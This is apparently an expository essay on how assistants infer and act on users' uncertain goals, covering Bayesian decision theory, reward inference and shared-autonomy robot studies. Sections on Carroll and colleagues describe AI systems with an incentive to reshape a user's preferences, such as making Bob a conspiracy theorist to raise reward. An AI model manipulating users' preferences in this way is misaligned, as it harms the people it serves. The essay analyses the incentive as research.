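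Adding "get some sleep" to the candidate goals doesn't let a single posterior express both uncertainties. Suppose someone trying to watch videos plays another one nine times in ten, and someone trying to sleep does so one time in ten. After three more videos, the odds that the user is trying to watch videos rather than sleep are 729 times higher. The posterior correctly rules out that the user is trying to sleep, but the user's judgment that they ought to be asleep hasn't changed.

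So keeping the full posterior protects an assistant against misreading the user's current goal, but not against serving a goal the user would rather not have.

### Inferring wants from engagement

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how badly behaviour can mislead us about what a person wants. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

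The model treats a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 looks ahead. With probability p, a video appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each one there is a probability q that it wants to continue. Watching a video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

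Expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Expected number of videos = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the user wants, and the second covers the ones they watch after they have had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 never opens the app, so the number of videos is zero.

For example, let W be 1 and v be 3.5 in two different feeds:

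| | q | p | Videos watched | Videos wanted | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Feed B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, including the average. A platform that records only session lengths therefore can't tell which feed it is running, however much data it collects.

The platform might also make matters worse while trying to help. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that it wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from its model of users rather than from greed. If the operator of Feed B raised p a little, sessions would get longer, which would look like success. At p = 0.92, the user's benefit would be −1.5, and users who had been watching more than ever would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the value that maximises engagement leaves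 the user with zero benefit.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign, because better videos lengthen them by raising q. Session length is a fair guide when little of the content is hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out whether a platform is in that situation. Asking people how long they had meant to stay would distinguish the two feeds, since the answers would be 10 videos for one and 4 for the other. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, but a platform needs only enough answers to tell whether its click data is reliable.

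Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, and treat system 1 as an obstacle. They acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description.

### When the assistant can change the objective

In Baker's switching rule, the assistant's actions don't affect which goal comes next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. A Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.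 Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can change both θ and the state of the world.

If one course of action is best according to every θ the person could come to have, the system should presumably take it. Often no course of action is, and Carroll and colleagues call such situations normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to choose whether the person's past, present or future evaluation counts.

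A natural choice is to score each moment by the objective the person holds at that moment and add up the scores:

Total = the sum over t of R(θₜ; what happens at time t)

Carroll and colleagues call the momentary objective "real-time reward". It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period use something close to it, because each click reflects the user as they are at that moment.

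However, a system can raise the total by changing θ. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will start wanting to. The first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each one after that scores 100 by his new standards. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead gets the highest total by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

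Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that the person cannot reverse. If the person's average long-run reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy causes the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. The desktop assistant could face the same incentive. If it books trips well and handles disputes badly, it would get more reward over a year if the user started thinking about travel and stopped disputing wrong charges.

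Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and exactly how each action would change it, so the incentive does not depend on uncertainty about θ. The incentive would remain even if the system had a perfect posterior over momentary objectives at every moment.

The obvious fixes also have problems. Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive in Bob's case, but it encourages clickbait, which scores well immediately but erodes the user's trust later. Scoring everything by the person's initial objective can make an old mistake permanent and the person miserable. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues also propose acting only in ways that every reachable version of the person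 would prefer to the system doing nothing, but in Bob's case this rules out every option except doing nothing. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use.

### The objection from paternalism

The objection to having the assistant serve the better goal, and stop the videos at midnight, is that this is paternalistic. The user is an adult who knows things about their evening that the assistant doesn't. For example, this might be the only hour they have had to themselves all day. An assistant that overrides what people are trying to do in favour of what they ought to want needs a theory of what that is, and the theory will come from its designers. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that if everything is scored by one "correct" reward function, somebody has to make the normative choice of which one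 it is.

The reply is strongest when the assistant's only reason for interfering is its own estimate of the user's welfare, and weaker when the user has set the limit. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Refusing would enforce Alice's own rule rather than the designer's, but it would still let her earlier decision override her present one. Carroll and colleagues leave the case open. If Alice made the rule because she expected moments like this, the assistant has good reason to at least remind her of it before placing the order.

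An assistant also has many options between overriding a goal and serving it with full effort. For example, it can choose not to queue the next video automatically, while still letting the person play it.

The objection also counts against the kind of influence that Carroll and colleagues describe. At present, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. A system that shows him some because he will come to enjoy them overrides his present goal, just as a system that confiscates his phone does. Respect for what people want now is therefore a reason to help with the momentary objective while they have it, but not to maximise the satisfaction of whatever objectives they can be brought to have later.

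## The most likely goal, the average objective and the whole distribution

Suppose the assistant is going to help with the user's momentary objective. Inverse planning supplies a probability for each possible goal, but to choose an action, the assistant also needs to know how good or bad each action would be under each goal. Decision theorists combine these probabilities and values in an action's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines this as the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

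After the search for the hotel receipt, the posterior was 0.63 for the claim, 0.12 for the trip and 0.25 for the dispute. Suppose the assistant can either fill in and submit an expense claim, or collect the receipts in a folder and leave the rest to the user. The table gives the payoffs compared with doing nothing.

| | Claim (0.63) | Trip (0.12) | Dispute (0.25) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
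| Submit the claim | 10 | −5 | −20 | 0.7 |
| Collect the receipts | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |

Submitting the claim saves the most work if the user wanted to file one. A user planning a trip would have to withdraw a claim they never meant to make. A user disputing the charge would be even worse off, because their employer would have a form listing the charge as a legitimate expense. The receipts are useful for a claim or a dispute and do no harm to someone planning a trip.

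An assistant that commits to the most likely goal looks only at the first column, so it submits the claim, with an expected payoff of 0.63 × 10 − 0.12 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = 0.7. An assistant that weighs all three goals collects the receipts, with an expected payoff of 0.63 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 ≈ 5.3. Committing therefore loses about 4.6, most of the expected payoff from collecting. Nearly all of that loss comes from the dispute, where the payoff is 26 higher for collecting than for submitting.

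More evidence of the same kind would not justify committing to the most likely goal. Receipt searches leave the odds of a claim versus a dispute at 5 to 2. Even with the trip ruled out, submitting is the better action only if a claim is more than 6.5 times as probable as a dispute, so the assistant should still collect after a hundred receipt searches.

### Why weighing every goal never does worse

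Let U(a, g) be the payoff of action a when the goal is g, and P(g) the posterior probability of g.

Expected payoff of a = the sum of P(g) × U(a, g) over every candidate goal g

The action with the highest expected payoff, a\*, has an expected payoff at least as high as that of the best action for the most likely goal, â, because â was one of the actions available when the assistant picked a\*. The same argument applies to any other way of choosing an action, such as drawing a goal at random from the posterior and acting on it.

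This guarantee applies to the average under the posterior, not to each result, and it is useless if the posterior is badly wrong. In the receipt example, the user is filing a claim 63% of the time, and the committed assistant then gets 10 instead of 6. Someone who judged the two assistants by what usually happens would prefer the one that commits.

The size of the loss depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. It can't exceed the probability that the most likely goal is wrong, multiplied by the most that a\* could gain over â under any other goal. So high confidence alone doesn't make committing safe. Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.95 and the dispute 0.05, but submitting during a dispute now has a payoff of −100. Submitting then has an expected payoff of 4.5, while collecting still has 6.

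### When committing costs nothing

Committing to the most likely goal loses nothing if the best action for that goal also has the highest expected payoff. This is always the case when one action is strictly best for the most likely goal and at least as good as any other for the rest. Suppose company policy forbids the assistant to submit forms, so it can only collect receipts or do nothing. Collecting is then best for a claim and for a dispute, and makes no difference to a trip. The assistant could commit to the claim at a probability of 0.34 and still choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

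The requirement that the action be strictly best matters. If collecting were also worth 10 to someone filing a claim, an assistant that considered only that goal would have no reason to prefer collecting to submitting, and might submit. Using the other goals to break such ties can only help, because it loses no value under the most likely goal.

Committing can also be right when no single action suits everyone. If the penalty for wrongly submitting during a dispute were 1 instead of 20, submitting would have an expected payoff of about 5.5, slightly more than collecting. Users with a dispute would still get the wrong help, but they are too few and lose too little to change the choice.

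An assistant that weighs the possible goals can still do worse on average than one that knows the goal. With that knowledge, it would get 10, 0 or 6, depending on the goal, for a probability-weighted average of 7.8. The expected shortfall from this average, called Bayesian regret, is 2.5 for collecting and 7.1 for submitting. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the lowest achievable regret is zero only if a single policy is optimal for every reward function that the posterior still allows. Otherwise, the assistant can close the gap only by learning more about the goal.

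### One averaged objective can replace the distribution

The two numbers in the last column of the payoff table make up the average objective, the payoff function obtained by weighting each goal's payoffs by its posterior probability. An assistant given only these two numbers, without the posterior, would still collect the receipts.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that this also works for long sequences of actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

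Value of policy π under reward R = the sum of w(s, π) × R(s) over every state s

Here w(s, π) is the expected number of visits to state s under the policy, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy and how the world works, but not on the reward function. Averaging over possible reward functions therefore leaves w(s, π) unchanged and replaces R(s) with its mean. So the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest expected value under the whole distribution. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates this result and adds that the converse holds, so the two problems have the same solutions.

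Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem in terms of losses from all starting states, combined by any of a family of norms. Their proof supports the theorem for each starting state separately, which is the case that matters to an assistant in a particular situation, but not for every norm.

The same idea had already appeared in medical decision-making. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, considered prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome, where the tests carry some risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often used one "universal" utility function for all patients, so they recommended testing for all women over 35. In the paper's decision model, the best choice depended considerably on how the patient felt about each risk. When those feelings are uncertain, Chajewska and colleagues recommend giving each outcome its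 mean utility and solving the problem as usual.

The loss in the receipt example therefore comes from using the most likely goal, not from using a single objective. The average objective is also a point estimate, but its payoff of 0.7 for submitting accounts for the 20 that a user with a dispute would lose. It need not match any user's possible goal, and here no possible user has payoffs of 0.7 and 5.3.

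The average objective can replace the distribution only if the assistant will learn nothing more about the user's goal. If the user next opens the card issuer's website, the assistant needs the distribution to compute a new average. A plan that responds to what the user does next can also do better than the best plan for the current average, so waiting and asking need separate treatment.

The proof also assumes that a policy leads to the same states whatever the reward function is. This assumption fails when the user keeps working, because someone filing a claim and someone disputing a charge will do different things with the same folder of receipts. The remedy is to calculate each action's value separately for each goal, including the user's likely response, and then average those values. The values in the payoff table already include that response, since collecting is worth 6 to a user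 with a claim only because that user will then submit it.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) used a rule of this kind in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and also tested it with people. For each goal, the rule computes the value of an assistant's action given how a user with that goal would respond, then weights these values by the posterior. When the posterior is spread over many goals, the best action under the rule is often to do nothing. On the desktop, if collecting were impossible and a wrong submission during a dispute carried a penalty of 25, submitting would have an expected payoff of about −0.6, so the assistant should do nothing. The rule evaluates actions as though the goal will become known after the next step, so it leaves out any value an action has in helping to reveal the goal.

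### Payoffs on a common scale

Everything so far assumes that a payoff of 10 under one goal can be compared with a payoff of −20 under another. Suppose the designer had recorded the dispute payoffs in units ten times as large, as −2 and 0.6. A user with a dispute would still prefer collecting to submitting, by the same proportion. But the expected payoffs would now be 5.2 for submitting and 3.9 for collecting, so the assistant would submit. Boutilier (2003) points out that choosing by an average over utility functions has this weakness, because the decision is sensitive to exactly how one represents each function.

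Rescaling a column can change which action has the highest expected payoff, but adding a constant to it can't, because that changes every action's expected payoff by the same amount. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats two utility functions as equivalent if they differ only by a shift and a positive scaling. An agent that is unsure which function is its own therefore has to normalise them before combining them.

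The choice of normalisation can decide the outcome. One could rescale each goal's payoffs so that the best available action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On the desktop, submitting then scores 0.63 and collecting 0.37. With only two actions, each action's score is the total probability of the goals that favour it, which ignores how much more serious a mistake is during a dispute than during a claim.

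Chajewska and colleagues instead assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 throughout. They use standard gambles to place other outcomes between these. For example, they ask whether a patient would take a pill that cures a condition with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The value of p at which the patient is indifferent determines the utility of living with the condition.

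The desktop assistant has an easier task, because all the candidate goals belong to one person. The designer could measure every payoff in minutes of the user's time, so that −20 means a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* showed that choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale, so the designer can't learn the scale by watching the user. A user who rarely makes mistakes during disputes may care more about disputes, or may find them easier.

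### The case for committing

With three goals, averaging takes a few multiplications, but it is much harder when the unknown is a reward for each of a thousand states. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the mean by drawing many reward functions at random from the posterior, and they have to check at each sampling step whether the optimal policy has changed. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, search for the mode directly by gradient ascent. They also show that five earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms amount to finding a mode under some choice of prior and likelihood. Much of the field was therefore already committing to the most likely objective.

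Choi and Kim argue that the mode can also lead to better behaviour. Their example is a row of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. An expert always tries to move right. An observer knows that the middle states give no reward and has to infer the rewards at the two ends. The best policy for the mode matches the expert's, while the best policy for the mean stays at the left end once it is there.

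This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. The reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them also satisfies the inequalities. The mean could fail to satisfy them only because the posterior gave some probability to reward functions under which the expert was making mistakes. The expert in the example made none, and an observer who knew this would have ruled those functions out. The mean would then have reproduced the expert's policy too.

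Choi and Kim also compared the two methods on larger grids. The table shows how far each method's policy fell short of the expert's, given the same prior and likelihood.

| Grid | Unknown weights | Mean, by sampling | Mode, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The mode did better than the mean in three of the four comparisons with a uniform prior. If the posterior were right and the mean exact, the mode could not do better on average over reward functions drawn from the prior. Its advantage must come from errors in the sampled mean, a likelihood that assigns too much probability to mistakes, or chance, since each figure is an average over only ten sets of training data. Errors in the sampled mean are a real argument for committing to the most likely goal, because an accurate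 mode may be more useful than an inaccurate mean.

In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the mean led to better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. They prove that this algorithm returns a mode when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the expert's whole policy. But the experts in these experiments were imperfect, so this wasn't a clean test of the mean against the mode either.

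Another argument for committing is that some help is useless until it is complete. Suppose the expense form and the travel booking each have three pages, and the probabilities of the two goals hover around one half. An assistant that fills in whichever page looks best after each click may finish neither form. An assistant that picks one and sticks to it will finish, and will be right about half the time. The problem comes from valuing pages separately rather than from averaging, since an assistant that switched to the most likely goal after every click would have it too. An assistant that compared whole plans would switch only on fairly strong evidence, because after two pages of the expense form, finishing takes one more page and switching takes three. But comparing whole plans under every goal requires the large calculation that committing avoids.

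An assistant that commits to one goal is also easier to follow. It can display "Preparing your expense claim", and the user can cancel with one click. An assistant that acts on an average of the goals has no such label to show. If the user values predictability, the designer can add it to the payoffs, and a committed plan may then have the highest expected payoff. That would justify choosing the plan after weighing all the goals, but not ignoring the other goals from the start.

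Weighing several goals need not lead to compromises that serve nobody, though some people worry that it does. Suppose a user wants a hotel in either Paris or Lyon, and the assistant doesn't know which. A room halfway between them is useless under both goals, so its expected payoff is lower than that of a room in either city. An assistant that booked it would be averaging the destinations instead of the payoffs. A compromise can win only if it is reasonably good under several goals, as collecting the receipts is.

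A designer might still overrate partial help. If a folder of receipts were worth x to a user with a claim or a dispute, collecting would have an expected payoff of 0.88x, which beats submitting whenever x is above about 0.8, far below the 6 assumed in this example.

### Suggestions the user can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied how hard it is to compute the best help when the assistant and the user take turns. In their model, the assistant sees everything except the user's goal, which stays fixed. They proved that deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if actions have no random effects. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long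 in bad cases.

The proof relies on users whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli describe these cases as pathological and turn to a more favorable model, in which the assistant suggests an action before each of the user's actions. If the suggestion is acceptable for the user's goal, the user takes it and the assistant scores 1. Otherwise, the user ignores it without penalty and takes an acceptable action instead. Finding the best strategy remains PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple greedy rule now has a performance guarantee.

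The greedy rule differs from committing to the most likely goal, though the two are easy to confuse. For each possible suggestion, the assistant adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals for which the user would accept it, then makes the suggestion with the highest total. Suppose the priors are 0.4 for the claim, 0.3 for the trip and 0.3 for the dispute. Only a user filing a claim wants the expense form, while a user with either of the other goals wants the hotel's website, to make a booking or to complain. An assistant that commits to the most likely goal suggests the form, which the user accepts with probability 0.4, whereas one that follows the greedy rule suggests the website, which the user accepts with probability 0.6.

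The guarantee comes from a halving argument. If the goals that would accept a suggestion hold at least half of the remaining prior probability, a refusal rules all of them out. If they hold less than half, then so do the goals that fit whatever the user did instead, because the assistant had chosen the suggestion with the highest total. Either way, no more than half of the remaining probability survives. After n refusals at most 1/2ⁿ is left, and the true goal is part of it, so:

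Number of refusals ≤ log₂(1 ÷ prior probability of the true goal)

With the original prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a user with a dispute would refuse at most two suggestions, however long the session lasted. The bound averaged over the goals equals the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty, and is about 1.5 here. An assistant that knows nothing about the prior can treat all goals as equally likely, and with a thousand goals the user would refuse at most nine suggestions. Fern and Tadepalli also show that the greedy rule is exactly optimal if each goal has only one acceptable action in each state.

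Committing to the most likely goal has no such guarantee, and it can perform badly even when mistakes carry no penalty. Suppose a user wants to stop at one of ten nested folders, which are almost equally likely, with a slight advantage for the outer ones. At each level, the current folder is the most likely destination left, so an assistant that commits to the most likely goal suggests stopping there. A user who wants the tenth folder refuses nine times, and the average over all ten destinations is about 4.5 refusals. The greedy rule instead suggests continuing until almost the end and never gets more than one refusal.

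The bound counts refusals, so it doesn't cover an assistant that acts without permission, such as by submitting a claim instead of offering to submit it. It also assumes that users never do anything unacceptable for their goal. Under the softmax rule, no action completely rules out a goal, so the halving argument doesn't apply.

### Guarding against bad cases

An action with a high average payoff can still carry a serious risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that Bayesian methods often optimise for the mean or the mode, although people in fields such as robotics, finance and healthcare want a policy that is robust to uncertainty about the true reward function. The strictest alternative is the maxmin rule, which chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest. In the desktop example, the worst payoff is −20 for submitting and 0 for collecting,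 so this rule also favours collecting.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied a rule of this kind to a robot whose designer had left something out. Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She forgets about lava, and the robot later encounters some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted, much as an observer treats an action:

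P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

The training environment had no lava, so every possible reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The posterior for that reward therefore matches the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the average objective treats lava as harmless ground, and the robot takes the shortcut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had inferred. Instead, their robot samples a set of reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

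The experiment used maps that were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. This was also true in a harder version, where the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier can misclassify lava as a target. The experiment didn't include a robot that planned for the posterior mean, so we can't separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of inferring what Alice meant.

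Unlike the average, the worst case also depends on a reference point. The desktop payoffs are relative to doing nothing. If we measure them relative to submitting instead, submitting scores 0 under every goal, and collecting scores −4, 5 and 26. The worst payoff is then 0 for submitting and −4 for collecting, so the cautious assistant submits the claim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this problem and compare several reference points. The robot's typical behaviour in training worked best in their tests, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

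Wang and Boutilier use minimax regret, which avoids this difficulty. They compute how far each action falls short of the best action for each goal, then pick the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Submitting falls short by up to 26 and collecting by up to 4, whatever the reference point. The units must still be comparable across goals.

Both rules ignore how probable each goal is, as long as it remains on the list. If the claim had a probability of 0.999 and the dispute 0.001, submitting would have an expected payoff of almost 10, but under both rules the assistant would still collect, for a payoff of 6. When the list is a random sample from the posterior, a larger sample makes the assistant more cautious because it is more likely to include the dispute. A sample of 100 would include it about 10% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 about 99% of the time.

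By the earlier inequality, a cautious rule can never have a higher expected payoff than averaging. If −20 already reflects how bad a wrong submission is, extra caution counts that harm twice. The argument for caution is stronger when the designer doesn't trust the numbers, as with lava, where the average reflects only the prior about something nobody considered. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids whatever it doesn't understand will also walk past a giant pot of gold. They expect that it will be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

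## Experiments on helping before the goal is known

In theory, an assistant that weighs every possible goal does at least as well on average as one that commits to the most likely goal. But its probabilities are approximate and it may have to act many times a second, so the advantage could be small or disappear in practice. Roboticists have tested for this advantage mainly in shared autonomy, where a person and a program control the same machine or work side by side on one task.

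The usual design in shared autonomy is predict-then-act, in which the program waits until it is confident of one goal and then helps with only that goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell proposed helping with all the goals at once from the start, and tested the idea on grasping objects. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues added studies of feeding and gift wrapping.

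### Moving towards several goals at once

Suppose a person is steering a robot arm with a joystick towards one of several objects on a table, and the program doesn't know which. Fifty times a second, the program goes through these steps:

1. It reads the joystick and updates the probability of each goal. The likelihoods come from the softmax rule, with costs in place of values.
2. For each goal, it computes the cost of making a given movement and then finishing the task.
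3. It averages these costs over the goals and moves the arm in the direction that lowers the average fastest.

Step 1 uses only the person's inputs as evidence, because the program could otherwise wrongly treat its own movements as signs of what the person wants.

Step 2 calculates the cost as if the program were about to learn the goal, as does the rule that Fern and colleagues tested. This shortcut is called hindsight optimisation, or QMDP. An exact solution would have to plan for every posterior the program might later hold, which is generally intractable for a moving arm. The shortcut underestimates future cost and leaves out the value of finding out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this matters little while the person keeps steering, because the program gets that information anyway. They also expect that a robot that treated people as a source of answers would frustrate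 them.

In their experiments, they simplify further by assuming that the person will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish alone. The cost then depends only on where the arm is. Far from an object, the cost per moment is constant, so the total cost of finishing grows with distance. The resulting movement is a sum of pulls towards the objects, each proportional to the probability that the object is the goal.

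Suppose two cups stand 4 units ahead of the robot's hand, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right. Each is 5 units away, so a full-strength pull towards the left cup is 0.6 to the left and 0.8 forward. The table gives the assistance at the hand's current position and at a point midway between the cups.

| Position of the hand | Left cup has probability 0.5 | Left cup has probability 0.8 |
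|---|---|---|
| 4 units short of the cups | 0.8 forward | 0.8 forward, 0.36 left |
| Midway between the cups | None | 0.6 left |

From the starting position, the arm moves forward at 80% of full strength even when the program gives the two cups equal probability, because moving forward brings it closer to both. Midway between the cups, no movement helps with both, so when the probabilities are equal the program leaves the choice to the person.

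### Grasping

The comparison system, called blend, mixed the joystick command with the robot's own movement towards the most likely goal. The robot's share grew with the program's confidence, which depended on how close the hand was to the nearest target. Beyond a set distance, the confidence was zero and the robot gave no help.

Ten people with some experience of robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joystick less. But they felt more in control with blend and tended to prefer it. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blend) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), although with so few people this was not statistically significant. One participant learned to work faster with hindsight optimisation but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

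Joystick recordings help explain the split. Some people who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blend often pushed against the robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known the goal, and found that the person would sometimes have been pushing against that movement too. The conflict was apparently about how to reach the object, which no probability distribution over objects could have resolved.

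### Feeding

The feeding study had 23 able-bodied participants, 22 of whom completed enough of it to analyse. They used a joystick to move a robot arm and line up its fork with one of three bites of food on a plate. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so people pressed a button to switch between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four systems: the joystick alone, blend, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite itself.

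Blend helped for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. With hindsight optimisation, people finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds on average. People first had to turn the fork to point downwards before they could bring it close to any bite, and this was the most tedious part. They had usually done it themselves by the time blend started to help, and one of them commented, "Most of the hard work was done by me."

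Blend was not significantly better than the joystick alone on success, time or mode switches. Hindsight optimisation was significantly better than blend on all three, though only just on success. Eight of the 22 people never needed to switch modes with it. People also liked it more than blend and ranked it higher, even though they again felt less in control.

These results are good evidence for helping early, but weaker evidence for keeping a probability distribution over the goals. The fork has to point downwards whichever bite the person wants, so an assistant that committed to the most likely bite at once, however unsure it was, could have turned the fork just as early. Blend did badly because it waited, and the study didn't test a system that committed without waiting.

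The comparison reasonably pairs commitment with a threshold, since an assistant that heads for one object at full strength on weak evidence will often go the wrong way. Hindsight optimisation needs no threshold because pulls in opposite directions cancel out. But a fairer test of commitment would vary the threshold, because a lower one would probably have made blend more useful here.

Full autonomy was the fastest, but people couldn't choose their food, and one complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked the joystick alone above both blend and full autonomy, though the differences weren't significant.

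When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, hindsight optimisation kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. The program assigned probabilities to which bite the person wanted, but not to where the bites were.

### Wrapping gifts

In the gift-wrapping study, a person and a robot sat on opposite sides of a row of four boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped each one, but they couldn't comfortably work on the same box at once. So the robot had to predict which box the person would take next and choose a different one.

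The predict-then-act robot waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then picked a different box and stamped it without checking the person's goal again. The robot using hindsight optimisation kept updating the probabilities and could change course partway through. A third robot ignored the person and stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed the results of 26.

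| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's working time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

A collision means the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Hindsight optimisation had no collisions, but its total time was significantly longer than that of either alternative. The robot that ignored the person had the shortest total time. People spent less time waiting for the robot under hindsight optimisation (0.46 seconds) than under the fixed order (1.62 seconds). Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three robots, but were lower after a collision.

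Neither the lost time nor the avoided collisions can be attributed to weighing the goals. The two faster robots used a more optimised motion planner, which probably explains much of their lead. The predict-then-act robot stopped watching once it had chosen a box. A robot that acted on the most likely box but kept watching would presumably have avoided many of the collisions too.

### Feeling in control

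In both joystick studies, people felt less in control when they had more help, whether or not they preferred the help. Better goal inference would probably not solve this. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot hand to objects while the robot's share of control varied from none to all. The program was given the target object, so it didn't have to infer the goal. As the robot's share of control rose, performance improved, but people had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are bringing about the result.

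Collier and colleagues propose a rough measure of part of this loss, the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. By that measure, hindsight optimisation can reduce the sense of agency from the start, while blend leaves it intact until late in the movement. They also describe an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took less effort but participants were on average more satisfied with manual control. This matters for the feeding results because the people most likely to use such an arm may value control differently from Javdani and colleagues' able-bodied participants.

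How much control people want also depends on who programmed the robot and how risky the task is. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot they had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of agency, even though it acted alone. For risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they more strongly preferred robots that prioritized their control.

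A designer can include the value of control in the costs. The 2015 version of hindsight optimisation already allows a penalty when the arm departs from the person's command. With a large enough penalty, the program would help less, but it could still weigh all the goals when choosing how to help.

### BRACE, a learned controller

BRACE is the system that *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* built around its model of cursor movements. The executed movement is a mixture:

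Movement = (1 − γ) × the person's movement + γ × an expert program's movement

A neural network sets γ, the level of assistance, from the state of the task, the nearby obstacles and the whole posterior over goals. In hindsight optimisation, the posterior also determines the direction of the assistance. Training adjusts the inference module and the controller together, so the inference module learns to avoid patterns of probabilities that lead to badly timed help.

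Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor around obstacles to a target. They tried five conditions, which produced 4,320 trajectories in total.

| Condition | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
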